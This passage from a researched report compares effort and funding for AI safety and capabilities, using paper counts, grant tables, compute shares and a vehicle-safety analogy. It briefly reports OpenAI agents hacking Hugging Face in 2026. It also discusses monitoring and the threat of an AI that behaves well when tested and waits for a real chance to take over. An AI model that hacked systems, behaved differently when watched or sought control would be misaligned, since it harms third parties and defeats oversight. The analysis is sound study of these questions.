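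That assumption is too strong, because many of the other papers apply existing methods to medicine, farming or finance without making AI more capable. The safety category is also broad. A study cited in the comments on McAleese's 2022 post found just over 400 new alignment papers and forum posts in 2022. The Observatory's total averages 5,000 papers a year, so most presumably cover subjects such as ordinary reliability rather than the control of very advanced systems.

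Small sorting errors also matter when the true share is small. If 2,000 of 100,000 papers are about safety, a program that recognises 80 percent of them finds 1,600. If it also mislabels 1 percent of the other 98,000 as safety papers, it adds 980 more. The published share would then be 2.6 percent instead of 2 percent, and more than a third of the papers counted as safety would be about something else. People could estimate the size of this error by reading a random sample of the labelled papers.

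Counting papers can leave out work that headcounts include, since companies keep much of their research secret and a policy adviser may publish nothing. It can also show growth that doesn't appear in headcounts. Alignment papers and posts rose twentyfold, from fewer than 20 in 2017 to 400 in 2022. Machine-learning papers as a whole doubled roughly every two years, a less than sixfold rise over the same period, so alignment's share of the total seems to have grown. But forum posts increased much faster than preprints, and a forum post can take only an afternoon to write, so the amount of alignment research probably rose by less than twentyfold.

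### AI agents as researchers

Headcount is a useful measure of effort only if people working on safety and capabilities do similar amounts of work. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, have made that much less certain. In September 2026, Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once on its main internal platform for research and engineering. That is nearly six for each of its 5,300 employees, including those who do no research.

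Claude models wrote 90 percent of contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the company's stock market filing, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). The average engineer was contributing 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic has also said that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of its AI development work. In thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, critics of the company cite that figure as a sign of racing.

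None of these figures converts easily into a number of researchers. An engineer who contributes 45 times as much code has not necessarily made 45 times as much progress, because the extra code may be repetitive or need more correction. Anthropic also used its own models to judge how much work Claude leads. An agent counted as running may be designing an experiment or waiting for a test to finish.

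How much the agents add depends heavily on how much of a researcher's work each one does. If each does a hundredth, 30,000 agents add the equivalent of 300 people, fewer than the safety staff Glass.ai found at the four companies. If each does a tenth, they add the equivalent of 3,000, nearly three times McAleese's total for the safety field.

Agents leave the ratio of capability work to safety work unchanged only if both sides get the same number of agents per person and use them equally well. Suppose a company has 100 capability researchers and 10 safety researchers, and an agent does a tenth of a researcher's work. If every researcher has ten agents, their output doubles and the ratio stays at 10 to 1. If the capability researchers get 50 agents each while the safety researchers keep ten, the capability side does the work of 600 people and the safety side the work of 20. The ratio of work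 rises to 30 to 1 while the number of people on each side stays the same.

The gap could also narrow. Anthropic has experimented with automated alignment researchers, and a small safety team that could direct thousands of them might catch up with a much larger group of people. This would work best on problems where a computer can check the answer. But agents may help capability work more, because a model's improvement at coding is usually easier to measure than whether it would behave well when nobody is watching.

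AI agents run on computing power, so how a company divides its computing power between safety and capabilities would now be more informative than how it divides its staff. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of its computing power to safety research under a new team. Olson recalls that the company dissolved the team within a year.

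## How much money goes to AI safety, and how much to capabilities?

Capability work gets between 8 and 1,300 times as much money as AI safety work, depending on what counts as each. The highest ratios compare spending on all the data centres that big technology companies are building with grants from charitable foundations. The lowest compare research spending at the leading AI companies with all spending on safety.

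Most of this uncertainty exists because no leading AI company is known to publish its full safety budget, and because a company's computing bill doesn't show how much it spends on making AI more capable. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions.

### Grants from foundations and donors

Foundations and private donors gave about $570 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals are sums of the entries in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list of funders that the charitable grants platform Manifund last updated on 1 November.

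| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | – | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
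| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million |

Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. Most of its money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and has contributed to Lightcone Commons. If the couple stopped giving, the field would lose most of its charitable funding.

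Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports a smaller total for 2025, $351 million, up from $168 million in 2024. That total covers technical safety, security and efforts to bring people into the field, while Manifund's counts every grant listed under two of Coefficient's funds. Coefficient committed another $352 million in August 2026. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says it directed more than $1 billion in 2025, but that figure covers all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare.

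Some of the estimates for 2026 are weak. Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring materials that it has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for everything it funds, including animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation had mentioned only about $130 million of grants in the relevant programme. If Longview and Macroscopic gave roughly what they gave in 2025, and the foundation gave $130 million, the total for 2026 would be about $1.5 billion, still well over twice the 2025 total.

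Adding up what funders give also counts some money twice, because some of them give to others on the list. Coefficient, for example, supports BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety and makes small grants of its own. Manifund thinks the overlap is too small to change the overall picture. Including the money that research groups receive would cause much more double counting. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments to one research group from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, all already in the table.

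### Money promised and money spent

Many of these sums are commitments to fund research over several years. Coefficient's recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be deceptive, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. If the two groups spend the money evenly, about $58 million of the $138 million will pay for work in the first year. Counting the full amount in the year of the announcement would overstate that year's work and understate the next year's.

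The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has a wider gap between the grants it has approved and the money it has paid out. By late September it had approved more than $750 million across all its programmes, which include medical research, and paid out nearly $200 million. At the same rate, it would have paid out less than $70 million of the $250 million that Manifund expects for AI safety. At the start of November the foundation still hadn't published a list of the safety-related grants that it said in June it was finalising.

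The $1.85 billion is best read as an estimate of what funders will commit in 2026, and actual spending on research is probably well below it. A funder that pays slowly may still keep its promise. New organisations need time to hire, and Coefficient says its own shortage of staff is the main thing that keeps it from giving more.

### Government money

Governments probably add much less. The British government announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and funds research. The institute's Alignment Project has a further £27 million, though some of that comes from companies and foundations. Two US government research agencies run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million each for a year of work on controlling and understanding AI systems.

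Most published totals for government AI spending cover AI of every kind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about $20.4 billion in government contracts and grants for AI in the US between 2013 and 2024, and about $3.7 billion in Europe. The US total averages $1.7 billion a year. If a tenth of that went to safety, which is probably a generous estimate, the resulting $170 million a year would not change the overall ratio of capabilities to safety spending much.

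### Safety spending inside AI companies

AI companies may well spend more on safety than all the foundations combined. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that companies regularly publish how they divide their computing power. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026. The share was about 12 percent within AI-driven research.

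Converting the 6 percent into dollars requires guessing how much of Anthropic's computing goes to research. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. That covered both developing models and running them for customers. If half of it went on research, and 6 percent of that on safety, Anthropic was spending about $540 million a year on computing for safety. If only a quarter went on research, it was about $270 million. These amounts would be between half and all of what the foundations in Manifund's list together gave the field in 2025.

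The 6 percent comes from a single week, and a big training run can change the share without any change in safety work. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computing power for research, 6 of them for safety. If a training run that was using 50 of the other units ends, safety's share rises to 12 percent. The figure also depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work, because much of that work makes models more useful too. An average over a year, with borderline work shown separately, would be more informative.

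The true share could also be higher. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company calls its estimates conservative. Anthropic also says that some safety research takes a lot of staff time but little computing power. Salaries and payments to outside testers would be on top of computing costs.

### What counts as capability spending

The largest figure in these comparisons is spending on data centres and other long-lasting equipment. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on these in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to totals the Financial Times compiled after the companies' first-quarter results. Some of this spending, such as Amazon's on warehouses, has little to do with AI.

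Much of the rest will run products for customers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. These shares include computing power used to serve customers. If the new data centres are divided the same way, less than $360 billion of the $725 billion will go to the companies building the most advanced models, and only part of that will pay for research.

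A total that includes what companies spend on serving customers is a poor measure of how much effort goes into capability research, because most of the money spent on customers would go on chips and electricity even if nobody trained another model. There is still a case for including it, since customers' payments help to fund the next model and a company can move chips between serving customers and developing models. Someone worried about the overall pace of AI may therefore care about the total.

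Investment in AI companies is another common measure. Stanford HAI puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025, including investment in companies that only use AI in their products. Investment is also different from spending. For example, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi's review of its stock market filing.

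Adding investment in AI companies to data-centre spending would also count some dollars twice. When an investor gives Anthropic $1 billion, Anthropic may pay it to Amazon for computing power, and Amazon may then spend it on a data centre.

The leading companies' spending on research would be the fairest comparison with safety research, but it is the hardest figure to find. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, more than its revenue of $4.6 billion, which suggests that a good deal of it went to research. It has also agreed to buy around $450 billion of cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and The New York Times puts all its computing deals at up to $807 billion over a decade. These are commitments over many years, some of them conditional, so they aren't comparable with a single year of safety grants.

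### The ratios

The bottom row and the last column of the table below depend on an estimate that five leading companies together spend about $45 billion a year on computing for research. The estimate assumes that Anthropic keeps spending at its rate for the first half of 2026, that half of its computing bill pays for research, and that the four other companies each spend as much as Anthropic. If all five devoted 6 percent of their research computing budgets to safety, the totals would be $2.7 billion for safety and $42 billion for capabilities.

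The broad safety total of $5 billion consists of that $2.7 billion, the $1.85 billion of expected grants, about $200 million from governments, and about $400 million in pay. The pay estimate is based on $1 million for each of the 373 safety staff that Glass.ai found at four companies.

| Capability spending | Grants given in 2025 ($0.57 billion) | Grants expected in 2026 ($1.85 billion) | All safety spending ($5 billion) |
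|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending planned by four technology companies for 2026 ($725 billion) | 1,270 to 1 | 390 to 1 | 145 to 1 |
| US private investment in AI, 2025 ($286 billion) | 500 to 1 | 155 to 1 | 57 to 1 |
| Computing for capability research at five companies ($42 billion) | 74 to 1 | 23 to 1 | 8 to 1 |

The ratio of 1,270 to 1 is too high because it compares spending planned for 2026 with grants from 2025. With 2025's capital spending of $410 billion, it would be about 720 to 1. The two left-hand columns also exclude what companies themselves spend on safety.

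The ratio of 8 to 1 is probably too low. Anthropic presents itself as unusually committed to safety, so its competitors may well give safety a smaller share. If the other four companies gave safety 1 percent of their research computing, the ratio would rise to about 13 to 1. It would rise further if the $42 billion for capabilities included researchers' pay.

The right comparison depends on the purpose. Anthropic's 94 to 6, or about 16 to 1, is the best available figure for how the companies building advanced AI divide their research effort, but it covers one week at one company. A ratio in the hundreds is reasonable for comparing society's total spending on AI with what independent groups have for checking it, as long as the larger sum is not all described as research. Capability work gets several times more money on any of these definitions.

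### Ratios in circulation

One online reference site puts capability spending at more than $100 billion and safety spending at $250 million to $400 million, a ratio of about 250 to 400 to 1. The site also says that capability work gets 10,000 times as much money as safety work, but with $100 billion of capability spending, that would mean only $10 million for safety. Another page on the site gives a ratio of 100 to 150 to 1. Different definitions could explain the gap between 150 and 250, but the 10,000 figure can only be an arithmetic mistake.

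The site's safety estimate is also out of date, since Coefficient Giving alone committed $352 million in one month of 2026.

Globaia's *Faster Than Oversight*, an online collection of charts about AI, gives a range of 200 to 1 up to 1,200 to 1. In its account, the ratio depends on whether all capital spending by big technology companies counts as AI spending, and on whether company safety teams count as safety. This reasonably explains why the estimates differ. The top of the range is close to the highest ratio in the table, but even the bottom is far above the ratios that use research spending alone.

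Globaia also says that the gap is growing, which is true in dollars. Capital spending exceeded safety grants by about $409 billion in 2025 and $723 billion in 2026. But the ratio between them fell from about 720 to 1 to about 390 to 1, because grants roughly tripled while capital spending rose by 77 percent. The ratio may have fallen by less than this, since we don't know how much of the grant money has actually been paid. Still, safety funding is unlikely to be growing more slowly than data-centre spending, because Coefficient's own figures doubled in 2025 and will probably almost triple in 2026.

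### Promises to spend a share

In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to safety work over four years. That quantity was fixed, so it would become a smaller share of the company's computing power as OpenAI bought more. If OpenAI later had ten times as much, the same quantity would be 2 percent of the total.

OpenAI may not have provided even that much computing power. Jan Leike, who co-led the team that was to use it, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had struggled to get enough. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never came close to providing the promised amount. If OpenAI had regularly published figures like those Anthropic published for one week, outsiders could have seen much earlier whether it was keeping its promise.

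*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in 2024 by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than twenty other researchers, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. At that minimum, they would spend two dollars on capabilities for every dollar on safety. Because the target is a share of the current budget, safety spending would grow as the budget grows.

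Anthropic would need to raise safety's share of its research computing more than fivefold to reach a third. If all five companies in the earlier estimate reached a third, they would spend about $15 billion a year on computing for safety, compared with $2.7 billion now. The extra $12 billion would be more than six times all the grants expected in 2026. But the call also covers ethical use, so work on privacy or discrimination could count toward the third without adding to research on losing control of AI.

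Newer proposals are more specific about where the extra computing power would come from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes an AI Futures Project plan to set minimum shares of computing power for safety research and for customers, which would leave capability research to absorb much of the cut. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model to compare taking computing power from capability research with taking it from customers.

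In the model, taking computing power from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers does not change when they arrive. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives but makes customers wait longer for better models. Taking computing power from customers causes a smaller loss if the finished technology would improve their services enough; otherwise, taking it from capability research does.

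Under Gan's main assumptions, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. These results depend on an assumption about how much safety researchers learn from extra computing power, which nobody has measured. They are much more useful for comparing ways to fund safety work than for forecasting what that work would achieve.

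The model also applies to promises like OpenAI's. Gan finds little downside to committing to a fixed share before anyone knows which safety methods will work, unless the safety work also makes AI more capable. That exception could be important, since training an AI to follow instructions is safety work that also makes it more capable.

### After the incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. The following month, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and said that new safety monitoring would add about 20 percent to the computing power it uses (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This figure is unrelated to the 20 percent OpenAI promised in 2023. If a job would cost $100 million without monitoring, the monitoring adds $20 million, or a sixth of the new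 total.

The ratio of safety to capabilities spending depends heavily on whether monitoring AI agents counts as safety. Monitoring can catch an agent's dangerous actions, so it reduces harm. But it also lets a company keep using agents it doesn't fully trust, and it doesn't necessarily teach anyone how to build safer ones. A company that counted monitoring could report a large increase in its safety share without giving its safety researchers any extra funding.

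Several funders have made new promises since September. Manifund lists these:

| Funder | Promise | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Computing power it values at $250 million, over five years, for research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents | $50 million |
| The German investor Jan Beckers | €50 million over three to seven years | €7–17 million |
| Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers | $5 million for safety research | No period given |

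The largest of them is in computing power, which Nvidia valued itself. Providing it probably costs Nvidia less than $250 million, because the company makes the chips and sells them at a high profit. Researchers who would otherwise have had to buy the computing power still benefit from its full value, but those who mainly need salaries benefit much less. Coefficient Giving also launched a programme in September to help people start new safety organisations, with grants from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

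Anthropic's promise could be far larger than all of these. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that in October the company committed 5 percent of its shares to a fund for the public good. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that the press has discussed for its stock market listing, the shares would be worth $75 billion, about 40 times all the safety grants expected in 2026. Anthropic hasn't reserved any of it for AI safety. It mentions donations to nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people, and help with AI's effects on jobs. If a tenth of the money went to safety over ten years, that would be $750 million a year, more than the field's foundations gave in 2025.

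Its co-founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, and Coefficient says it is expanding the field partly to prepare for a possible surge in donations. Money from AI companies and their founders could make safety researchers dependent on the industry they are supposed to check. The Astralis Foundation accepts no money from the major AI companies or their employees for this reason, and Coefficient by default gives away any shares it gets by investing in AI companies. If most new safety money comes from fortunes made in AI, funders with rules like these will control a shrinking part of safety funding.

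## What does the comparison with vehicle safety show?

Anthropic's split of about 16 to 1 between capability and safety research is hard to judge without knowing what is normal in other industries. People on both sides of the debate compare AI with cars, which became far less deadly over the twentieth century. Some use the history of cars to predict how AI safety will develop, and others ask what share of a mature industry's effort goes to safety. The comparison also supports an objection to counting safety work at all, because much of what makes a car safe is good engineering.

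### What people use the comparison to argue

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wrote in a commentary carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2017) that "we messed up with cars and then invented seat belts." He thought learning from mistakes had worked for cars but was an "awful strategy" for more powerful technologies such as nuclear weapons. In IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*, he applied the same reasoning to superintelligent AI, which he said people need to get right the first time.

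Yann LeCun draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. He expects AI to become safe through "a process of iterative refinement", as cars and aeroplanes did, according to a statement reproduced in the forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*. Mistakes may hurt some people, he wrote, but "will not wipe out humanity". He and Tegmark agree about what happened with cars but disagree about whether humanity would survive its early mistakes with AI.

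In a 2017 forum discussion, *Couldn’t the money spent on AI safety research be better spend*, one contributor estimated that AI research got about 100 times as much money as AI safety research, and thought it would be "weird" for a project to spend only 1 percent of its effort on making sure it did what it should. Judging whether that share is unusually low requires a comparison, which an established industry such as carmaking might provide.

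The same contributor quoted a remark that civil engineers talk only about building bridges, not about "building bridges that don't fall down". The speaker wanted AI researchers to treat safety as part of the job too. But the remark can also support the objection, because if safety is already part of the job, a count of specialists leaves out most of the safety work. AI companies made this argument when Parmy Olson counted their safety staff.

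A defender of fast development can also use cars to argue that AI safety is well ahead of schedule. In Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024), the reporter responded to the finding that only 2 percent of AI papers were about safety by asking how many papers on car safety had come out before the Model T. Presumably very few had, so AI researchers started early compared with carmakers. But a late start was tolerable for carmakers only because each crash killed so few people.

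### How cars became safer

People were dying in traffic before 1900. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes a New York newspaper's account of a cab that knocked down and killed a man named Bliss in September 1899. The driver was charged with manslaughter and acquitted.

Congress didn't pass a national law on vehicle safety until 1966. The year before, the lawyer Ralph Nader had published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of neglecting safety in their designs. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and the scandal helped build support for the law. The first federal standards took effect on 1 January 1968, more than 68 years after Bliss died.

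In 1966, about 5.5 people died in traffic for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) reports a rate of 1.10 for 2025, which is 80 percent lower. An estimated 36,640 people died in 2025, compared with an average of more than 50,000 a year in the 1970s, when Americans drove much less.

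Progress has been uneven, however. The fatality rate was 1.08 in 2014, slightly lower than in 2025, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. It rose after 2014 and has only recently come back down. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts it at 0.99 for the first three months of 2026, but the start of the year is usually safer than the rest.

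Better vehicles explain only part of the fall in the road death rate since the 1960s. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that technologies covered by the federal standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019. Slightly fewer people than that now die on the roads each year, so deaths would be roughly twice as high without these technologies. The death rate has fallen fivefold since 1966, so other changes, such as safer roads, less drunk driving and better emergency medicine, account for a further factor of more than two.

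The estimate of lives saved is less certain than the count of deaths. Jensen, a reporter for the news organisation FairWarning, explains that police record who dies in a crash but may not record that a passenger survived because of a seat belt. NHTSA therefore has to use a statistical model to estimate how many more people would have died in cars with less safety equipment.

Much of the gain in vehicle safety came from getting people to use a known solution, the seat belt, rather than from research into new ones. Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* reports an earlier NHTSA estimate that seat belts saved more than 330,000 of the 613,501 lives saved from 1960 to 2012. The seat belt was an old invention, but many drivers refused to wear it. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) notes that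 seat belt use climbed dramatically over the five decades it covers, so more people benefited from equipment already in their cars.

### Did carmakers wait for the law?

Carmakers did some safety work before anyone required it. Simons (2024), in *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS*, estimated how much safety equipment has added to the price of new vehicles since 1968. He counted equipment as voluntary to the extent that carmakers were already installing it before NHTSA proposed to require it. These are his figures for the average passenger car, in 2019 dollars:

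| Model year | Voluntary equipment | Equipment due to federal standards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | $258 | $94 | $352 |
| 1980 | $261 | $308 | $570 |
| 1990 | $352 | $559 | $912 |
| 2000 | $705 | $927 | $1,632 |
| 2010 | $845 | $1,424 | $2,270 |
| 2019 | $823 | $1,604 | $2,428 |

In 1968, nearly three quarters of the equipment counted was voluntary. By 2019, the standards accounted for two thirds of a much larger total. So the market produced some safety by default, as optimists expect it to with AI, but much less than cars have today.

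The table probably overstates the effect of regulation, because Simons assumes that voluntary installation would have stayed at its old level if NHTSA had not stepped in. If a tenth of new cars had a device when NHTSA proposed to require it, he attributes installation in the other nine tenths to the standard, even though customers might have come to demand the device anyway. Nobody can observe what carmakers would have done without the law, and the same problem would affect any estimate of how much safety work AI companies would do without outside pressure.

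### What share of a car's price pays for safety?

NHTSA's contractors take vehicles apart, weigh the pieces and estimate what each one cost to make. They then add 51 percent for the manufacturer's fixed costs and the dealer's markup. By this method, safety equipment made up 9.2 percent of the price of an average new car in 2019, or $2,428 out of $26,385. It made up 5.9 percent of the price of an average light truck or van.

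The car figure means buyers spent about ten dollars on everything else for each dollar of safety equipment. For light trucks the ratio was 16 to 1, the same as Anthropic's. If the five leading AI companies devoted 9.2 percent of their estimated $45 billion of research computing to safety, they would spend about $4.1 billion a year on it. At Anthropic's 6 percent, they would spend $2.7 billion. By this standard, AI safety looks only modestly underfunded.

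But this calculation compares equipment with research. A car's price covers its airbag, while AI safety research is closer to inventing the airbag. Suppose a carmaker spends $100 million designing an airbag, then installs it in every car at $100 each. If it sells 10 million cars, it spends ten times as much on equipment as on research. If it sells only 1 million, it spends the same amount on each. So you can infer almost nothing about safety's share of research from its share of a car's price.

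The monitoring that an AI company runs whenever someone uses its models is a closer match for safety equipment. OpenAI expects its new monitoring to add about 20 percent to its use of computing power, while safety equipment adds about 10 percent to what a car would otherwise cost. The higher percentage doesn't show that OpenAI's models are safer than cars, because engineers know far more about what a seat belt does than about what AI monitoring might miss.

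To compare AI research with vehicle research, we would need to know what share of carmakers' and governments' spending on vehicle research goes to safety. Even then, a mature industry's share may be a poor target for a young one, because carmakers can build on a century of crash data while AI developers still have to find out which methods work.

### Where the count starts

NHTSA's figures also show one possible way to answer the objection that safety is inseparable from good engineering. Simons separated the two by taking the equipment that every vehicle had by 1965 as a baseline. He left out the cost of that equipment, which included basic brakes, a horn and windscreen wipers, and counted what manufacturers later added or changed mainly to meet the standards.

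The 9.2 percent figure is usable, but it understates the full cost of safety. It excludes basic brakes, even though a car needs them to be safe as well as to be usable. Simons also left out newer features such as automatic emergency braking and lane keeping, because they were not linked to a federal standard.

Similarly, researchers could count AI safety spending as whatever companies spend beyond an agreed baseline, such as a model that already follows instructions well enough to sell. The total would still depend on the baseline, but outsiders could compare companies and see whether spending was growing. The bridge remark is therefore a good reason to distrust any single ratio, but counting is still worthwhile.

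NHTSA defends its standards by comparing their costs with their benefits, not by arguing that 9.2 percent is the right share. Simons and colleagues estimated that safety equipment cost $38 billion in 2019, including the fuel needed to carry its extra weight. They valued the deaths, injuries and damage it prevented at $882 billion, or 23 times the cost. Even without the value people place on life and health, the economic losses it prevented, such as medical bills and missed work, were about five times the cost.

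Advocates of AI safety can't yet make a calculation like this, because nobody knows how much a given piece of research lowers the chance of catastrophe. The car figures show only that safety equipment was excellent value for money in one industry where people could measure its effects.

### Why engineers can learn from crashes

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder now called Coefficient Giving, explains the main weakness of the analogy in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, published on Cold Takes. "I wish AI safety research were like car safety research," he writes. Carmakers run crash tests to learn roughly what would happen in a real accident, then have test drivers try the car where there is little traffic. If a fault still gets through, it usually leads to a handful of accidents, a recall and a better design.

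Traffic deaths are also common enough to study statistically. About 100 people die on American roads every day. Suppose a device would save a tenth of the 20,000 people a year who die in cars without it. Deaths would fall by 2,000, while chance alone would rarely change the total by more than about 300. If only ten people a year died in such cars, the device would save one, and no one could distinguish that from chance.

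Since 1975, NHTSA has used data from real crashes to find out which safety technologies work. Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* describes evaluations of nearly every life-saving device introduced between about 1960 and 2010. The Regulatory Review reports that 31 types of technology reduced deaths but that antilock brakes did not. Without data from a large number of crashes, regulators might still believe that antilock brakes save many lives.

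An extinction-level outcome would offer no such data. Each car crash is a separate event, and people can redesign cars afterward. The United States could keep improving its vehicles despite nearly 2.1 million road deaths between 1968 and 2015. Nobody would be left to learn from human extinction, and people who had permanently lost control of their future could not use what they learned.

Laboratory tests are also less reliable for AI. A car can't tell that it is in a crash test, but an AI system might recognise a test and behave better during it. Karnofsky points out that even car tests have produced misleading results. In 2015, American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed engines to turn on their pollution controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide.

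Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught Volkswagen partly by testing its cars on real roads. He worries most about an AI system that behaves well until it gets a real opportunity to take over. Developers have no safe equivalent of the road test for such a system, because giving it a real opportunity would be too dangerous and it may recognise a fake one.

One forum post, *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, argues that the alignment problem could be fatal even if it were fairly easy. A badly built steam engine breaks and, at worst, kills its driver. In the post's example, though, an inventor must get the engine right on the first attempt, without having heard of brakes or steering. People would fail to solve many solvable problems under those conditions. The main dispute is whether AI developers really face them.

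### Do smaller AI incidents provide enough warning?

AI systems already fail in ways that people survive. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* describes several crashes caused by faulty software, including one in March 2023 in which a driverless car run by Cruise hit the back of a bus. Engineers can study such crashes much as they study any others. According to the article, human error has moved from the driver to the programmer, where it is harder to spot in advance and takes a lot of real-world testing to find.

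Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, applies this way of thinking to AI in general. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades and people to stay mostly in control. If so, institutions would have time to respond to accidents, as they did with earlier technologies.

The events of summer 2026 give this view some support. OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face hack within about a month, far faster than carmakers and governments responded to road deaths. But OpenAI's agents caused further incidents in September, so the quick response may not have fixed the problem.

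Small incidents, like forecasts of smaller losses, are a poor guide to a disaster that doesn't grow out of smaller ones. An AI system that tried to seize power whenever it had a 1 percent chance of success would, on average, fail 99 times before succeeding, giving people plenty of warning. A system that waited until its chance was 95 percent would probably give no warning.

In *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, a commenter on a debate between LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the more important technical disagreement. The commenter thought the two sides differed on how much warning people would get and how reliably companies such as Meta would stop if they could not make AI safe.

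The history of cars is discouraging on the second point. Carmakers and politicians could see people dying in crashes every year, but Congress didn't act until 1966. LeCun may be right that engineers can fix problems step by step, but they need their employers or governments to make them do it in time.

### Aircraft, medicines and the Moon landing

LeCun often uses aircraft rather than cars as his example. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he said it would have been stupid in 1960 to send a thousand people across the Atlantic on an untested jet. Airliners became very safe through decades of careful engineering, and he expects the same of AI. TIME's editors added a note about the harm caused by that trial and error. The example supports testing before release, which most of LeCun's critics also want, but it doesn't address their worry that tests may miss the failures that matter most.

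Other writers compare shares of investment. *We have no science of safe AI*, a report by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, claims that drug companies and the nuclear industry often invest more in safety than in performance. If so, AI's safety share would look very low. But the claim depends on which spending counts as safety. A clinical trial tests whether a drug is safe and whether it works, often in the same patients, so its cost could count as either. Spending by drug companies and nuclear operators also partly reflects the strict licensing rules they must meet before they can sell anything.

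*How Hard a Problem Is Alignment?*, a 2026 forum post, compares total effort instead of shares. Its author estimates how many person-years different projects took and concludes that AI safety is probably harder than developing the steam engine but easier than the Apollo programme. He guesses that the work is 10 to 20 percent done and that, at the current rate, it won't be finished before superintelligence arrives, so he wants the field's growth rate to more than double.

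This approach takes into account how hard the problem is, which every ratio in the car comparison leaves out. An industry could spend half its budget on safety and still fail if the problem is very hard, or succeed with 1 percent if it is easy. But the post's conclusion depends on guesses about how hard the problem is and how much time remains. A reader who expects superintelligence to take decades longer could accept the rest of the argument and see much less need to hurry.

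## Does a small share mean that safety work is underfunded?

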